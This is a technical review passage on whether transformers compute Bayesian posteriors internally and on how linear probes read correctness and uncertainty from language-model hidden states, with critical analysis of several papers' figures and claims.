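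This posterior is over the two kinds of coin, not over the model's weights. The probabilities of the two kinds change as the model reads the flips, while the weights stay fixed. A model could give the exact probabilities for the coin and still give no indication of whether another trained copy would produce the same ones.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the argument into a method. They repeatedly drew an artificial dataset from a chosen prior, hid some of its labels and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest. The resulting prior-data fitted network can predict labels for a new dataset in one pass, with no further training. They tested it on Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which the posterior predictive has an exact formula. When the network was given two points on a curve, its averages and confidence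 intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness of the curves was also unknown, which rules out an exact formula, the network came closer to the optimum than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar match for a problem in which the transformer has to infer the prior from the data. The difference between the transformer's estimates and the exact Bayesian ones was small compared with the error the exact method makes without the true prior.

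### Belief states in the residual stream

A correct prediction does not show that a transformer's activations contain the posterior behind it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for that posterior in transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the rules of such a process can keep a probability for each state and update it after every token. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities the belief state.

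One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and starts again. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the process is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. The next token is a 50/50 guess in both cases, so the output entropy is 1 bit. But the uncertainty about the state of the process is 0 bits after "01" and 1 bit after "10".

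Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens. The exact belief states for this process form a fractal when plotted. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream to the exact beliefs reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

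In Mess3, the belief state can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so an accurate model's last hidden state must contain it in some form. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on them, is a better test because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the exact beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The regression worked only when it combined the activations of all layers.

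Shai and colleagues say that a model keeps information the next token does not require because it may need that information for a later token. They did not test whether the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule internally. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so training produces the linear encoding even though the task does not require it.

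Attention handles all earlier tokens in parallel, so a head cannot update a belief one token at a time. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the partial update that a head can make under this constraint. This update predicted the attention patterns and vectors of trained models in detail.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives existing language models long sequences from hidden Markov models. After 15,000 tokens, linear probes recovered the belief states from the residual stream. The paper checks whether next-token probabilities alone could explain this. For Mess3, the probes found nothing beyond those probabilities, which is the correct result for that process.

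*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text that follows a hidden eight-state process. The model's residual stream contained a noisy version of the exact posterior. A control model trained on ordinary text could predict the current state better than chance, but a linear map recovered the posterior from it poorly. In natural text, nobody knows in advance which hidden variables to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for them in a pretrained model. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

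### Matching 20 symbols

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured how closely a small transformer's uncertainty follows the exact value. In their simplest task, a secret rule matches each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The model sees some of the pairs and then has to predict the output for a new input. At query $k$, it has seen $k-1$ outputs, and the other $21-k$ are equally likely. The exact entropy is therefore

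$$H_k = \log_2(21-k).$$

This is 4.32 bits at the first query, 4.25 at the second and 1 at the nineteenth. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible rules, far too many to memorise.

On 2,000 new rules, the entropy of a model with 2.67 million parameters differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. But a model could match the entropy by counting pairs while ruling out the wrong symbols, because the exact entropy depends only on $k$ as long as inputs never repeat. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions. For new inputs, the average divergence was 0.0008 nats, small enough to show that the model was mostly ruling out the right symbols.

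The task also allows a direct comparison between attention entropy and justified uncertainty. A head could attend evenly to the $k-1$ outputs already shown, using value vectors with one coordinate per symbol. Its output would be $1/(k-1)$ in the coordinate of every used symbol and 0 in the others. A feed-forward layer can turn each positive coordinate into a very low logit, and softmax then divides the probability equally among the remaining symbols. This model computes the exact posterior, but its attention entropy is $\log_2(k-1)$.

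| Query | Outputs already used | Attention entropy | Outputs still possible | Posterior entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 bits | 19 | 4.25 bits |
| 10 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| 19 | 18 | 4.17 bits | 2 | 1 bit |

As with the head that pools measurements, attention becomes more diffuse while the model becomes more certain.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trained model differently, saying that attention is spread out in the first layer and narrows in deeper layers onto the hypotheses that are still possible. This is hard to take literally, since the outputs that are still possible are by definition the ones that have not yet appeared as outputs.

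### Tracking a hidden state

A harder task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence comes from a newly generated process, whose probabilities appear at the start of the prompt. The exact uncertainty can rise or fall from one token to the next, so counting tokens is no longer enough to track it.

The transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits with 20 observations, the length used in training. It rose to 0.0125 bits with 30 observations and 0.0288 with 50. Agarwal and colleagues consider the smooth increase strong evidence that the model learned a general step-by-step procedure. The errors are still small, but the error at 50 is about 380 times the error at 20, so the procedure seems at least partly tied to the training length.

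Another of their experiments shows that accuracy at the training length can be misleading. They trained a version with no attention in its top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits with 20 observations, but 0.56 bits with 30 and 1.79 bits with 50.

They also compared the transformer with three other networks. An LSTM is an older design that reads tokens one at a time into a fixed-size memory. Mamba is a newer design that also uses a fixed-size memory, and the input controls what the memory keeps. The MLP is a plain feed-forward network that receives the whole context at once. In a third task, recall, the network receives pairs of symbols and must later give the partner of one of the symbols.

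| Network | Error on matching | Error on hidden Markov models | Accuracy on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | no better than chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference needs three abilities, and that only the transformer has them all: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs forward as the hidden state changes, and looking up stored items by content. Each ability corresponds to a single task, so this conclusion nearly restates the table. They acknowledge that other training settings might narrow the gaps. Still, Mamba's results show that a network can track uncertainty accurately without attention weights.

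Several figures in the paper conflict. The table gives the transformer an error of 0.049 bits on hidden Markov models, about 650 times the 0.000075 bits in the main result. The paper attributes this to the table's use of a smaller model, but it lists that model at 2.7 million parameters and the more accurate one at 2.68 million. The layer sizes listed for the more accurate model imply about 7 million parameters. For the same task, the paper reports an average divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance (the share of probability in the wrong place) of 0.018. If both are averages over the same predictions, they are incompatible, because a divergence that small limits the distance to about 0.007.

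The paper also describes the target once as the next observation and once as the hidden state. Uncertainty about the two can differ, as the sequences "01" and "10" showed. It is still reasonable to conclude that small transformers can come close to an exact posterior, especially since Müller and colleagues found the same with a different method. The claim of an error below a ten-thousandth of a bit needs an independent check.

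### Where the small models encode entropy

To find out which layers are responsible, Agarwal and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the exact posterior entropy from the residual stream just before an attention or feed-forward layer, then applied the same probe just after it. Feed-forward layers reduced the probe's error the most. They infer that these layers do most of the numerical updating, while attention mainly moves information to where it is needed.

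The probes support the narrower conclusion that feed-forward layers do most to make entropy linearly readable. Attention might collect all the necessary evidence in a form that the probe cannot read until a feed-forward layer transforms it. The figure caption for this result is also contradictory, because it defines both negative and positive values as improvement.

Removing any one layer from the matching model raised its entropy error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. So attention is essential to the computation, even if entropy becomes readable elsewhere.

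Agarwal and colleagues also followed the matching model through training. Between 100,000 and 150,000 steps, its attention maps hardly changed, but its predicted entropy became more accurate, mainly at late queries, where few outputs remain. In the same period, the attention outputs for these low-entropy cases spread from a tight cluster into a smooth curve ordered by entropy. Attention entropy is computed from the attention weights, so it would also have hardly changed and would not have shown most of this improvement.

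The curve does not prove that the model represents uncertainty itself. With no repeated inputs, ordering the cases by entropy is the same as ordering them by the number of pairs seen. The hidden Markov task would separate the two orderings, but the researchers show the curve only for the matching task.

In Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, the same researchers explain why attention might settle first. Let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at one position. The gradients for the attention score $s_j$ and the value vector $v_j$ are then

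$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\Big(u \cdot v_j - \sum_i a_i\, u \cdot v_i\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = a_j u.$$

The score gradient vanishes once all the tokens the head attends to are equally useful. For example, if two tokens have identical value vectors, moving attention weight from one to the other does not change the output. The value gradient remains as long as a different output would lower the loss, so the values can keep improving after the attention weights have stopped changing.

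This derivation covers one head in one layer, without a residual stream or normalisation. In a supporting experiment, a model whose value parameters were trained at ten times the normal learning rate needed 430 steps on average to reach the loss that ordinary training reached in 1,000. This result fits the explanation, but a higher learning rate can speed up training for other reasons.

### When the kind of rule is unknown

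In the matching task, the model can learn during training that every rule is an arbitrary matching. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) makes the kind of rule uncertain too. Half of its sequences use an arbitrary matching of 16 symbols, and the other half use a rule from a more structured class. One such class is rotations, which add the same number to every symbol, wrapping from 15 back to 0.

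Any single pair fits some rotation. But after three pairs that fit the same rotation, the probability that the rule is a rotation has risen from 50% to 99.5%, and the exact entropy of the next output is only 0.056 bits. For an observer who considered only arbitrary matchings, the entropy would still be 3.7 bits.

When the tokens were ordinary numbers, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to make this inference, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. In another version, every sequence gave the symbols new meanings, explained at the start of the prompt, and the error was 1.28 bits. The model still ruled out outputs that had already been used, but it never learned to favour rotations, so it remained far too uncertain whenever the rule was a rotation. Increasing its size to 316 million parameters lowered the error only to 1.17 bits.

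Dalal and colleagues attributed the failure to having to combine two skills. A model trained only to translate the symbols back into numbers reached 100% accuracy, while one that had to translate them and then add the numbers reached 18.6%. Guessing would give 6.25%.

The models did much better on rules that swap symbols in pairs, so that if A gives B, then B gives A. Recognising such a rule requires matching symbols but no arithmetic, and the error was about 0.01 bits even when the symbols changed meaning in every sequence. The models failed on rules of the form $ax+b$ even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits, and a model nine times as large did no better.

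Each of these tasks has an optimal prediction, but the theoretical argument does not guarantee that training will find it, and training sometimes failed to. A model can also eliminate possibilities correctly and still have the wrong uncertainty if the possibilities it started with don't include the right kind of hypothesis.

Dalal and colleagues also gave the task with swapped pairs to five commercial language models, all released in 2025 or earlier. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, but it was wrong by 0.55 to 1.07 bits on average. These figures are rough because the researchers had to estimate each distribution from the five most likely tokens or from 20 samples. Unlike the small transformers, the commercial models were also not trained on the task.

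### The same measurements in open language models

In language, unlike in all these tasks, nobody can list the hypotheses or calculate the exact posterior. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked in open language models for the patterns they had seen in the small models. Even a correct posterior about the context would not show whether a fact recalled from training is true. Researchers study that with separate probes for factual correctness.

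The researchers collected the value vectors at the last token in the last layer for 75 varied prompts and found the direction along which these vectors vary most. They then correlated each prompt's position along this direction with the model's output entropy. Across three models and two sets of prompts, the size of the correlation ranged from 0.14 for Pythia-410M on mathematics to 0.59 for Llama 3.2 1B on mixed prompts. With 75 prompts, a correlation of 0.14 could easily be chance. Even the higher values are weak evidence of a separate representation of uncertainty, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from nearly the same hidden state.

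A labelling task is closer to the earlier tests. Each prompt contains up to eight examples such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. The researchers calculated an exact posterior by assuming a rule for how reliable the labels are. The table compares the results with how much attention entropy fell between the first and last layers on other prompts.

| Model | Fall in attention entropy | Correlation of main axis with exact entropy | Error in output entropy |
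|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86% | about 0.80 | 0.31 bits |
| Pythia-410M | 82% | about 0.70 | 0.44 bits |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 0.79 | 0.23 bits |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31% | about 0.65 | 0.36 bits |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5% | 0.03 | 0.59 bits |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, did worst on every measure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the compression, but they did not run the labelling task on a comparable DeepSeek model without it. Among the other four models, sharper attention was not associated with better uncertainty estimates. Attention sharpened much more in Pythia than in Llama, yet Pythia's output entropy was less accurate. Growing attention sinks could also account for some of the sharpening, because the researchers did not exclude them.

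The formula for the assumed posterior depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, so shuffling the labels among the words in a prompt should not change the posterior. In the models, however, shuffling removed most of the movement along the axis, so they seem to have responded to whether the labels fit the words. Agarwal and colleagues treat shuffled prompts as containing no evidence, but that does not follow from their formula.

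The paper also gives conflicting figures for how dominant the main axis is. For Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, the axis explains 79.6% of the variation in value vectors in a table but 12–25% in the text. For Phi-2, the share explained by the top two directions is 60.6% in one place and 34% in another.

The most informative experiment tests whether the model uses the axis. In Pythia-410M, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the axis from one set of labelling prompts, then removed it from the value vectors at five layers while the model processed another set. The correlation between position on the axis and output entropy dropped from 0.27 to 0.07. This drop was almost guaranteed, since the intervention deletes the quantity being correlated. But the accuracy of the model's uncertainty on the labelling task changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction left the correlation largely intact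 and slightly improved that accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's inference but does not carry it out. Elsewhere the paper states that they did not intervene on these structures, apparently a leftover from an earlier draft. Their conclusion fits the result, but removing the axis was a mild test because a correlation of 0.27 means it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the ranking of prompts by entropy. The information that shapes the model's confidence could lie along other directions, or in components such as entropy neurons, which adjust how spread out the next-token probabilities are.

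## Reading uncertainty from hidden states with trained probes

With enough checked answers, researchers can train a probe to predict from a language model's hidden states whether its answer is right. They use correctness because it is easy to check for a question such as the capital of Australia, while nobody can calculate how uncertain the model ought to be. Such probes often rank right answers well above wrong ones, but it is less clear what they detect and whether they still detect it when the questions change.

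### How to train a probe

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, follow the usual steps. They ask a model several thousand short questions and have a second language model, GPT-4.1, mark each answer as right or wrong. On a sample, GPT-4.1's marks matched human marks 90.3% of the time. They record the hidden state at one token, train a probe on it and test the probe on new questions.

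The probe is a logistic regression. From a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ so that $\hat p$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Only the position of $h$ along the direction $w$ affects the score. If $w\cdot h+b$ is 0, the probe gives a probability of 50%, and if it is 1.39, the probe gives 80%. Kyriakou and colleagues use a weighted average of all layers as $h$, while many other researchers pick a single layer.

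How well the probe works also depends on which token's hidden state it reads. With Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and French trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.73 at the last token of the question and 0.82 at the last token of the answer. At the end of the question, the model has not yet generated an answer, so the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get that question right.

The test questions should be about different facts from the training questions. Otherwise the probe can do well just by recognising a fact, as Aiersilan's probes on synthetic facts may have done. A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the model's answers are right. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, predicted correctness from activations at the first token of the answer with about 75% accuracy. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, their best classifier on hidden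 states reached 78.5% on trivia, but predicting "right" every time would have reached 73.5%.

### What the labels say

Probes can predict different things, depending on the labels they are trained on. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a classifier to estimate, before a model answered a question, whether it knew the answer. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, credit Azaria and Mitchell with showing in 2023 that a simple classifier on hidden activations can predict whether an answer is truthful. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy.

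To measure semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. The table compares semantic entropy with the other two targets for ten sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Ten sampled answers | The answer given | Correct? | Share of samples correct | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
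| 10 Canberra | Canberra | Yes | 100% | 0 bits |
| 6 Canberra, 4 Sydney | Canberra | Yes | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 10 Sydney | Sydney | No | 0% | 0 bits |

A semantic entropy probe estimates the last column from a single pass through the model, without sampling ten answers each time. Training it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But even a perfect probe would miss an error that the model makes consistently, such as always answering "Sydney".

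Probes that use only the question are closer to Kadavath and colleagues' original. Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that such a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly before it had written a word. The probe's score also correlated with whether the model said "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 trivia questions and collected six answers to each, one by taking the most likely token at each step and five by sampling. Their probe could predict from the end of the prompt whether any of the six would be right. It was worse than the entropy of the first answer token at distinguishing errors the model repeated in most samples from errors it rarely repeated. Sadeghi and Becker stress that their labels show whether sampling can produce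 a right answer, which does not prove that the model knows the fact or recognises its own mistake.

### More elaborate probes

Some recent probes use the changes in the hidden state from layer to layer. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fit Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer's change to the hidden state from the state before it. They fit one set of regressions on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they calculate how much more likely the actual changes are under the first set than under the second, and a final regression combines these comparisons into one score. The table gives AUROCs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

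| Model | Output confidence | Raw hidden states | Bayesian regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

The regressions added almost nothing to a probe on the raw hidden states. "Bayesian" here refers to a posterior over the weights of the added regressions, given the researchers' training data, not to one that the language model computes about the answer.

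Eusebi and colleagues describe the path of the hidden state with eleven geometric features. Let $m_\ell$ be the output of the feed-forward layer in layer $\ell$ at the last token of the prompt, and $s_\ell$ the sum of these outputs up to that layer. One feature, cumulative coherence, is the length of the sum divided by the total length of the steps:

$$\frac{\lVert s_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{k\le \ell}\lVert m_k\rVert}.$$

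When two layers add vectors of equal length, the coherence is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they cancel out. Other features measure how large each step is, how sharply the path turns, and how well each step lines up with the final sum.

They tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets. For every possible share of the questions, they kept the answers with the highest confidence and calculated the error rate among them, then averaged these error rates. Their probe gave a lower average error rate than output confidence on 41 of 45 model-dataset pairs. Using the probe instead of output confidence reduced the average from 50.5% to 28.7% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, but changed it by at most 0.8 percentage points for any model on a reading comprehension dataset.

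The full probe also uses output confidence, which it multiplies with the geometric features. Without that input, it still did better than output confidence on 35 pairs. There are eleven geometric features, but the probe calculates them at every layer, and it has 640 inputs for a model with 32 layers. The features also overlap, since four of them depend on the same cosine.

A larger classifier on the raw hidden states sometimes did much better than the geometric probe. For Qwen2.5 7B on summaries, its average error rate was 10.6%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of probe under matched conditions and also found raw hidden states and attention features hard to beat.

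The geometric features might still help explain how errors arise. Eusebi and colleagues interpret errors on the summaries as premature commitment, where the path turns towards its endpoint too early and a late layer then disrupts it. But by their coefficients for Qwen2.5 14B on that dataset, answers are more likely to be correct when the path is more aligned with its endpoint around the middle of the network, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

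### Calibration when the base rate changes

A probe can produce well-calibrated probabilities even if the model contains no calibrated quantity, because the probe learns from labels how often answers with a given hidden-state pattern are right. For example, if a probe gives a score of 0.8 to 100 of its training answers and 80 of them are right, the score is calibrated for those answers.

Suppose someone then uses the same probe on harder questions, where only 200 of 1,000 answers are right. If the hidden states of right answers and those of wrong answers each look as they did before, the probe again gives a score of 0.8 to 16% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones. That makes 32 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so an answer that scores 0.8 now has a 50% chance of being right.

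If $\pi$ is the share of right answers in training and $\pi'$ the share in use, the probability $p'$ that corresponds to an old score $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In the example, scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 now mean 6%, 20%, 50% and 83%. Their order is the same, so the AUROC does not change. The model and the probe are also unchanged. The hidden state contained evidence that favoured "right" by four to one, and the training labels gave the base rate needed to turn this evidence into a probability. A regression on a subject's Wikipedia page views could give calibrated probabilities in the same way, even though page views are not inside the model.

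Some training methods use the wrong base rate of errors. Eusebi and colleagues weight right and wrong answers equally in training, as if half of all answers were wrong. If only 10% are wrong, an error score of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 10%. Their title refers to calibrated uncertainty, but their main measure depends only on ranking, which they note is different from calibration.

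Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe on French questions and tested it on other languages without further training. The table gives their results for Qwen3 8B at the last token of the answer, on trivia questions (MKQA) and translated MMLU questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the probe's probabilities and the share of answers that are right.

| Language | MKQA: answers right | AUROC | Calibration error | MMLU: answers right | AUROC | Calibration error |
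|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

Across all language pairs, they find that ranking gets worse as the languages become less similar, while calibration depends more on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. They attribute the calibration errors to changed base rates.

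That explanation can't be complete. On MKQA, the model is equally accurate in French and Spanish, yet the calibration error rises from 0.12 to 0.20. On MMLU, accuracy falls from 27% in French to 22% in Russian. By the formula above, that drop could shift the correct probability for any score by at most 7 percentage points, but the calibration error rises by 26 points. The hidden states must also have moved along the probe's direction. If every Russian hidden state moved by the same amount, all the probabilities would be wrong but the ranking would stay the same.

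### Transfer to other datasets and tasks

In an early test of transfer between tasks, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes trained to detect hallucinations in text that a model writes from a given source did not transfer to other tasks. The paper suggests that each probe may have learned quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks should help, or that the tasks may have no signal in common.

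In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues applied probes at the exact words that answer a question, such as "Canberra" within a longer sentence. For Llama 3 8B, the probes' AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96 on five datasets when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they tested probes on a different dataset, they also compared them with a score calculated from the model's output. This comparison is a stricter test than an AUROC above 0.5, which a probe could reach by detecting output confidence. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the probes transferred between similar types of task but failed between different ones.

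Later studies mostly agree. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probe did poorly on mathematics. When Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of training, their probe did better than output confidence in only some cases. They cite a 2025 study by Azizian and colleagues, which found that the directions separating true from false answers are nearly at right angles for different tasks. If two directions are exactly at right angles, moving along one does not change the score on the other.

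A probe that reads only one layer may fail on a new task partly because the usable signal is in another layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. They also found that instructing the model to judge correctness changed the directions and how well the probes generalised.

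Transfer works better if the task stays the same. The French probe still ranked Spanish and Russian trivia answers nearly as well as French ones. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between models, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, so an AUROC of 0.80, for example, would fall to between 0.74 and 0.77.

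A probe can also transfer successfully by detecting hard questions. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge whether each was correct. They trained predictors for whether the program worked and for whether the model's verdict was right. These can differ, since a model that rejects a faulty program is right even though the program doesn't work.

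No predictor of verdicts transferred reliably between a benchmark of algorithm puzzles and one of practical programming tasks. Predictors of program correctness did better, largely because they identified problems on which the model tended to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing working programs from failing ones for the same problem.

A probe can have a high AUROC across problems even if it detects only how difficult each problem is. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine work, and ten for a hard problem, of which one works. A probe that detects only difficulty gives all the easy problem's programs one score and all the hard problem's programs a lower score. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 programs but 0.5 within each problem. The probe would help someone decide which problems need checking, but not which program to choose for a given problem.

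Campos and colleagues also restricted the probe to a part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They found this part by training for one that transferred the verdict when copied from one example into another. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on this part was the most robust predictor of verdicts across programming languages, with an AUROC 0.09 higher than that of output confidence. The advantage did not hold consistently for OpenAI's gpt-oss or across benchmarks.

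### Misleading context

False information in a prompt changes both how often the model answers correctly and the evidence the probe uses. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B passages with the correct answers replaced by wrong ones, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 71% to 36%. For a probe trained without these passages, the drop in accuracy alone would lower the chance that an answer scored 0.8 is correct from 80% to about 48%.

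The errors may also look different from ordinary ones. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared three models' answers with no added context, with a correct passage and with a misleading one. For questions that a model mostly got right without context and mostly wrong with the misleading passage, adding that passage tended to lower the uncertainty estimated from the model's logits, at least for the most confident tokens of each answer.

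Zhou and colleagues say that their probes capture these changes in behaviour. But they tested the probes on questions without added context, where the version that averages several tokens had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.83. They did not test whether that version would flag an answer the model had copied from a false passage.

Liu and colleagues tried to judge the passages instead. They measured how closely the output resembled the parts of the passage that received the most attention, and compared this with how much the feed-forward layers changed the prediction. The resulting score distinguished correct from incorrect passages better than asking the model for its confidence did. However, the score measures how much the model relied on the passage rather than its memory, and a model can rely heavily on a false passage.

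### Separating missing knowledge from randomness

Correctness labels do not show whether a model got an answer wrong because it lacked knowledge or because nobody could have predicted the answer. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model is unsure of the next token and the large model is confident, as might happen after "The capital of Australia is", the paper counts the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both are unsure, as they might be after "My favourite colour is", it counts the uncertainty as aleatoric.

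Linear probes on the small model accurately predicted where the large model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text worked on others. This suggests that the small model's hidden states contain information about whether its uncertainty could be resolved. But the distinction depends on what the large model has learned, so a fact that neither model has learned counts as aleatoric even if a document could supply it. A probe might also learn which kinds of token tend to have one right answer, such as capital cities and dates, without detecting whether the small model has learned that answer.

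Zhou and colleagues try to separate the two kinds using a single model's logits. They treat the $K$ largest logits $a_k$ as amounts of evidence and define epistemic uncertainty as

$$\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

Higher logits therefore mean less epistemic uncertainty. But softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. With $K=2$, logits of 10 and 8 give an uncertainty of 0.10, while logits of 30 and 28 give 0.03, although both pairs give token probabilities of 88% and 12%. Ordinary training rewards only the probabilities, so it does little to make the overall level of the logits measure evidence. The formula's output may still correlate with errors, but researchers would have to show this for each model.

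A probe's reading of a hidden state can also be uncertain. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) replaces a single probe with a probability distribution over probes. It separates uncertainty due to having too few labelled examples of a concept from uncertainty due to the concept itself being fuzzy. Researchers can use this to judge how far to trust the probe's reading, but not how sure the model is of its answer.

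### Recall or truth

The strongest challenge to correctness probes is that they may detect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to say that Obama studied in Chicago, which the paper counts as correct, or that he was born there, which is false. The model draws on the same strong association in both cases, so its hidden states may look alike. A made-up birthplace for someone the model has never read about would come from a different process.

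To test this, they prevented the last token of a question from attending to the name of the question's subject and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. Then they trained separate detectors to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error.

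| Detector | Llama 3 8B: associated errors | Llama 3 8B: unassociated errors | Mistral 7B: associated errors | Mistral 7B: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

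Page views, which contain no information about the particular answer, identified unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it also declined 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished associated errors from correct answers.

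Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors. A score with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the other kind would therefore have an AUROC of 0.89 on all errors, and its weakness on associated errors would be easy to miss. But associated errors made up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) supports a related objection. It compares a hidden-state probe with simple features of the prompt, including the question's category. Accuracy ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% across categories. Over all questions, the hidden state improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper argues that a model has to encode its own decision to refuse, but need not encode whether an answer is correct.

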